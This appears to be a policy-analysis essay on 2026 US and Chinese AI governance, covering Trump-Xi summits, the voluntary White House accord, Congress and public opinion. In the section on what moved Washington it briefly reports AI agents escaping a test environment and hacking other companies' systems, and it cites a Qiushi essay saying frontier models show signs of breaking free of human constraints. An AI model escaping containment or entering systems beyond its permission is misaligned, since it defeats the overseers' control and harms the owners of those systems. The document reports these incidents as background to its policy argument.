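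A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). The organisation is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI, so it is poorly suited to restraining the most advanced developers.

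Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference the next day. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Most of the speech was about growth, openness and help for poorer countries, and he proposed no limit on AI training.

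The conference chair went a little further in a statement published by Xinhua as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026). The chair asked the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in their research and add the necessary guardrails to their models. The chair also asked governments to assess and respond to AI's effect on jobs, the worry Chinese people mention most often in surveys.

### The September summit

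Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced few concrete results, although DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* mentions new consultation channels of uncertain promise. Xi's return visit in September came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. On 21 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other.

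On 24 September, before the leaders' talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same and that the American guardrail was the Justice Department. Xi then repeated his call for human control of AI in his remarks at the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

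Xi wanted human control of AI and Trump wanted to stay ahead, but neither asked his own companies to train smaller systems. The Straits Times reported that Beijing had rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, so Trump may have been right about China's position on limits.

The White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed all of this. The fact sheet used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua used "artificial intelligence".

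These were small items in a long list. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* also mentions tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, and two pandas for an American zoo. Before the talks, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had predicted a hotline. He said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

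### Who drafted the White House accord

On 29 September, three days after Xi returned home, Trump met technology executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to four things:

- to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
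- to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

The accord is voluntary. It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The text says "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

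The idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He sat next to Johnson at the state dinner for Xi on 24 September, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then suggested to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, that the large AI companies agree on a set of principles before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring them in. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) gives this sequence, citing Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Gold's account relies on an unnamed source, but Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026) also credits Zuckerberg with the draft, and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

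A company covered by the accord wrote the first version, and the president signed it five days after the dinner. The accord still includes some of what the public wanted. Large majorities of Americans favoured independent safety standards, and the accord provides for outside audits. But it sets no penalty for failing an audit and does not require the companies to slow down.

### Congress and the midterms

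In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law, and Sanders called for a ban again in early December. It would bind companies in the United States but not in China, so it does not resolve Trump's objection.

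Congress did little else before the elections. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted action to slow AI development, and former President Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI. But neither Johnson nor Jeffries offered concrete steps, and the House went into recess on 17 September until after the elections.

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. AI was a major issue in the campaign, but the result does not show that voters wanted an AI treaty. Much of the anger concerned data centres, water and electricity bills, and voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump can still veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

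The result could even make an agreement with China harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised Beijing. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress convenes. A bill already before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Beijing would probably treat that as a red line. American voters who wanted both a Democratic Congress and cooperation with China may therefore get only a Democratic Congress.

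### Chips and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

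The most specific result of the meeting is known only from an interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This account is broader than Bessent's and does not mention military operations.

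Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

Trump described the talks in different ways. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He told Fox News that they both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on these together. Yet on the day of the meeting he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

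| Step | Confirmed in writing | Known only from remarks or news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai conference, July 2026 | Xi's speech; the chair's statement | None of importance |
| Washington summit, September | A dialogue and a channel for incidents, confirmed by both governments | Bessent's hope for a shared view of goals and threats |
| White House accord, September | Four voluntary controls, signed by six companies | Zuckerberg's part in the drafting; a ten-member oversight committee that Trump was considering |
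| Shenzhen meeting, November | China's account of Xi's call for human control | Human involvement in major military operations; "joint guardrails" |

### What moved Washington

The timing of these steps seems at first to favour the campaigners. In mid-September, polls by YouGov, Politico and CBS News found that Americans were worried about AI and that many were willing to cooperate with China or slow development. By the end of the month, Washington had a dialogue with Beijing and an accord with the companies.

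But officials had planned the dialogue before most of those polls were finished. The state-owned newspaper China Daily mentioned a planned AI safety dialogue between the two countries in an editorial on 14 September. YouGov's poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative ended that day, and the CBS News survey had not started. Officials could have been responding to earlier signs of public concern, but these results did not prompt the talks.

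Trump also knew, or could easily have known, that the public was worried when he refused to slow AI development. Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll, circulating that weekend, in which 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Trump, Bessent and Johnson explained their positions by citing China, security and the duties of companies, and none of their remarks quoted here mentions a poll. This proves little, because politicians seldom admit to following polls, but it means campaigners lack the kind of evidence that exists for the 1980s, when officials discussed public opinion in private.

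Accidents better explain what the accord contains. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Hindustan Times. In the accord, the companies promise to keep their models from hacking or otherwise entering systems they were not meant to, which addresses those incidents almost directly. The incidents alarmed voters, executives and officials at the same time, so public worry and government action could have risen together without one causing the other.

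The appeals from the heads of AI laboratories had a more limited effect. Amodei and Altman made it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsiders' fantasy, and two weeks later both their companies signed an accord on controls and audits, but it left out the slowdown Amodei had asked for. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, replied that companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

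Companies had a strong interest in the outcome and spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI. The spending shows that companies could reach politicians in ways that most worried voters could not, but it does not show that anyone bought a policy, and the industry was paying for both sides of the argument.

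Voters may still have influenced the accord indirectly. Zuckerberg and Johnson had reason to discuss regulation because Congress was under pressure to act, partly from the public. A company that expects voters to demand a law may offer a voluntary promise first. If that happened here, public opinion helped produce an accord that served to keep the public from getting a law.

Trade explains much of what happened with China. Washington had used chips in bargaining since at least July 2025, when it lifted a ban on selling one Nvidia chip to China shortly before a round of trade talks. In November 2026 Trump put off tougher limits, saying, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." His cabinet was also divided, with Bessent complaining that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain chips. Guo thinks this dispute and a scandal over Nvidia chips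 allegedly diverted to China have made safety talks less likely, because Beijing does not know whom to talk to.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI also has an older origin. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden was leaving office and faced no election, and the public alarm of 2026 had not begun. Bessent's version extends that agreement from nuclear weapons to major military operations. Officials who had worked on the subject for years could have produced it without pressure from voters.

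Electoral pressure had a clearer effect on politicians' positions on data centres. Politicians in both parties distanced themselves from the projects as local opposition grew, while Trump, who was not on the ballot, kept supporting them. Candidates evidently responded to voters on AI when the harm was nearby and they could promise to stop it themselves.

### What moved Beijing

Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attack. The China Daily editorial called it a "self-serving" attempt to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi,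 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

They had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei's essay also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and to crack down on Chinese companies that allegedly copied American models. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with tighter controls looks like a way to keep China permanently behind.

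State media had treated the idea more favorably when it came from a Chinese scientist. In February 2026 China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi, headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*. Zeng told People's Daily (2026) that it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush humanity into disaster. He wanted an effective international body to coordinate governance. He also said developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty, so his version of restraint would require more from the United States than from any other country.

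Chinese officials take the danger seriously. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body updated the official AI safety framework. The new version warns that AI is tending towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that AI may develop beyond human control. Amodei had given the same reason for caution two days earlier. But The Straits Times reports that the framework's safeguards are not meant to hold back Chinese companies.

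The strongest warning came on 16 November, in an essay signed Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. The essay states that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. It argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

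Its remedies are much milder. The essay blames unilateral export controls and small clubs of countries for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. A follow-up article on *Qiushi*'s website recommends that countries first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, none of which would slow the training of AI models.

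Public opinion hardly figures as a reason for any of this. The *Qiushi* essay mentions public sentiment when it describes how criminals used fake content to stir it up in several countries, which treats opinion as something to protect from manipulation. Xi and *Qiushi* say China founded its new organisation in response to demands from developing countries. Those demands come from other governments, whose support Beijing wants, and not from Chinese citizens.

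The leadership also seems more worried about catastrophe than the public is. In surveys from 2024 and earlier, few Chinese students saw AI as a threat to humanity, and in the seven-country experiment of 2025, Chinese respondents gave safety almost no priority over innovation. If leaders had simply followed these opinions, *Qiushi* would have had little reason to publish an essay about human survival. Officials and scientists probably reached this view by watching the technology. The essay may also have been partly a message to Washington, since it appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

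An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks in September reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain AI. That could include public concern, but this is an outsider's judgment, and the official did not identify who was worried. Chinese opinion may also have changed since the surveys, but nobody has published evidence that it did or that Xi acted on it.

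### What people wanted and what they got

The American public got weaker versions of several things it favoured. Most voters wanted to work with China on catastrophic risks, and the two governments now have a dialogue. Most wanted independent safety standards, and six companies have promised outside audits. A large majority supported a treaty against autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, but Bessent has described an unwritten understanding about major military operations. Many Americans also wanted companies to slow down, and neither government has acted on this.

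Trump's accord looks like a symbolic response, of the kind that Hagemann and colleagues found among European governments. It followed weeks of public argument, and Trump announced it with some ceremony. He could tell worried Americans that the companies had signed it and that Xi wanted guardrails too, and still tell everyone else that he opposed international regulation. He risked little by saying either. The dialogue and the military understanding fit this description less well. They look more like work that officials had begun for their own reasons and that the public happened to approve of.

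In China, policy and opinion match more closely. The surveys found strong support for government regulation, worry about jobs and little desire for a pause. Beijing has issued safety rules, promised to attend to jobs and refused to slow down. The government's control over what people read makes it especially hard to tell whether the opinion or the policy came first. Its policy on international talks is easier to attribute, because it came from leaders who feared losing control of AI and wanted to escape American export controls.

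Campaigners could reasonably reply that three months is too short a test. In the 1950s and 1960s, worry about fallout took years to produce a test ban, and the first results were also talks and temporary promises. The next chances for change are the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet, the start of the new Congress in January, and the end of the tariff truce that has kept relations calm, on 10 January 2027. If public opinion were driving policy, Trump would probably offer Xi a limit that he refused in September, without a new accident or a trade concession to explain the change.
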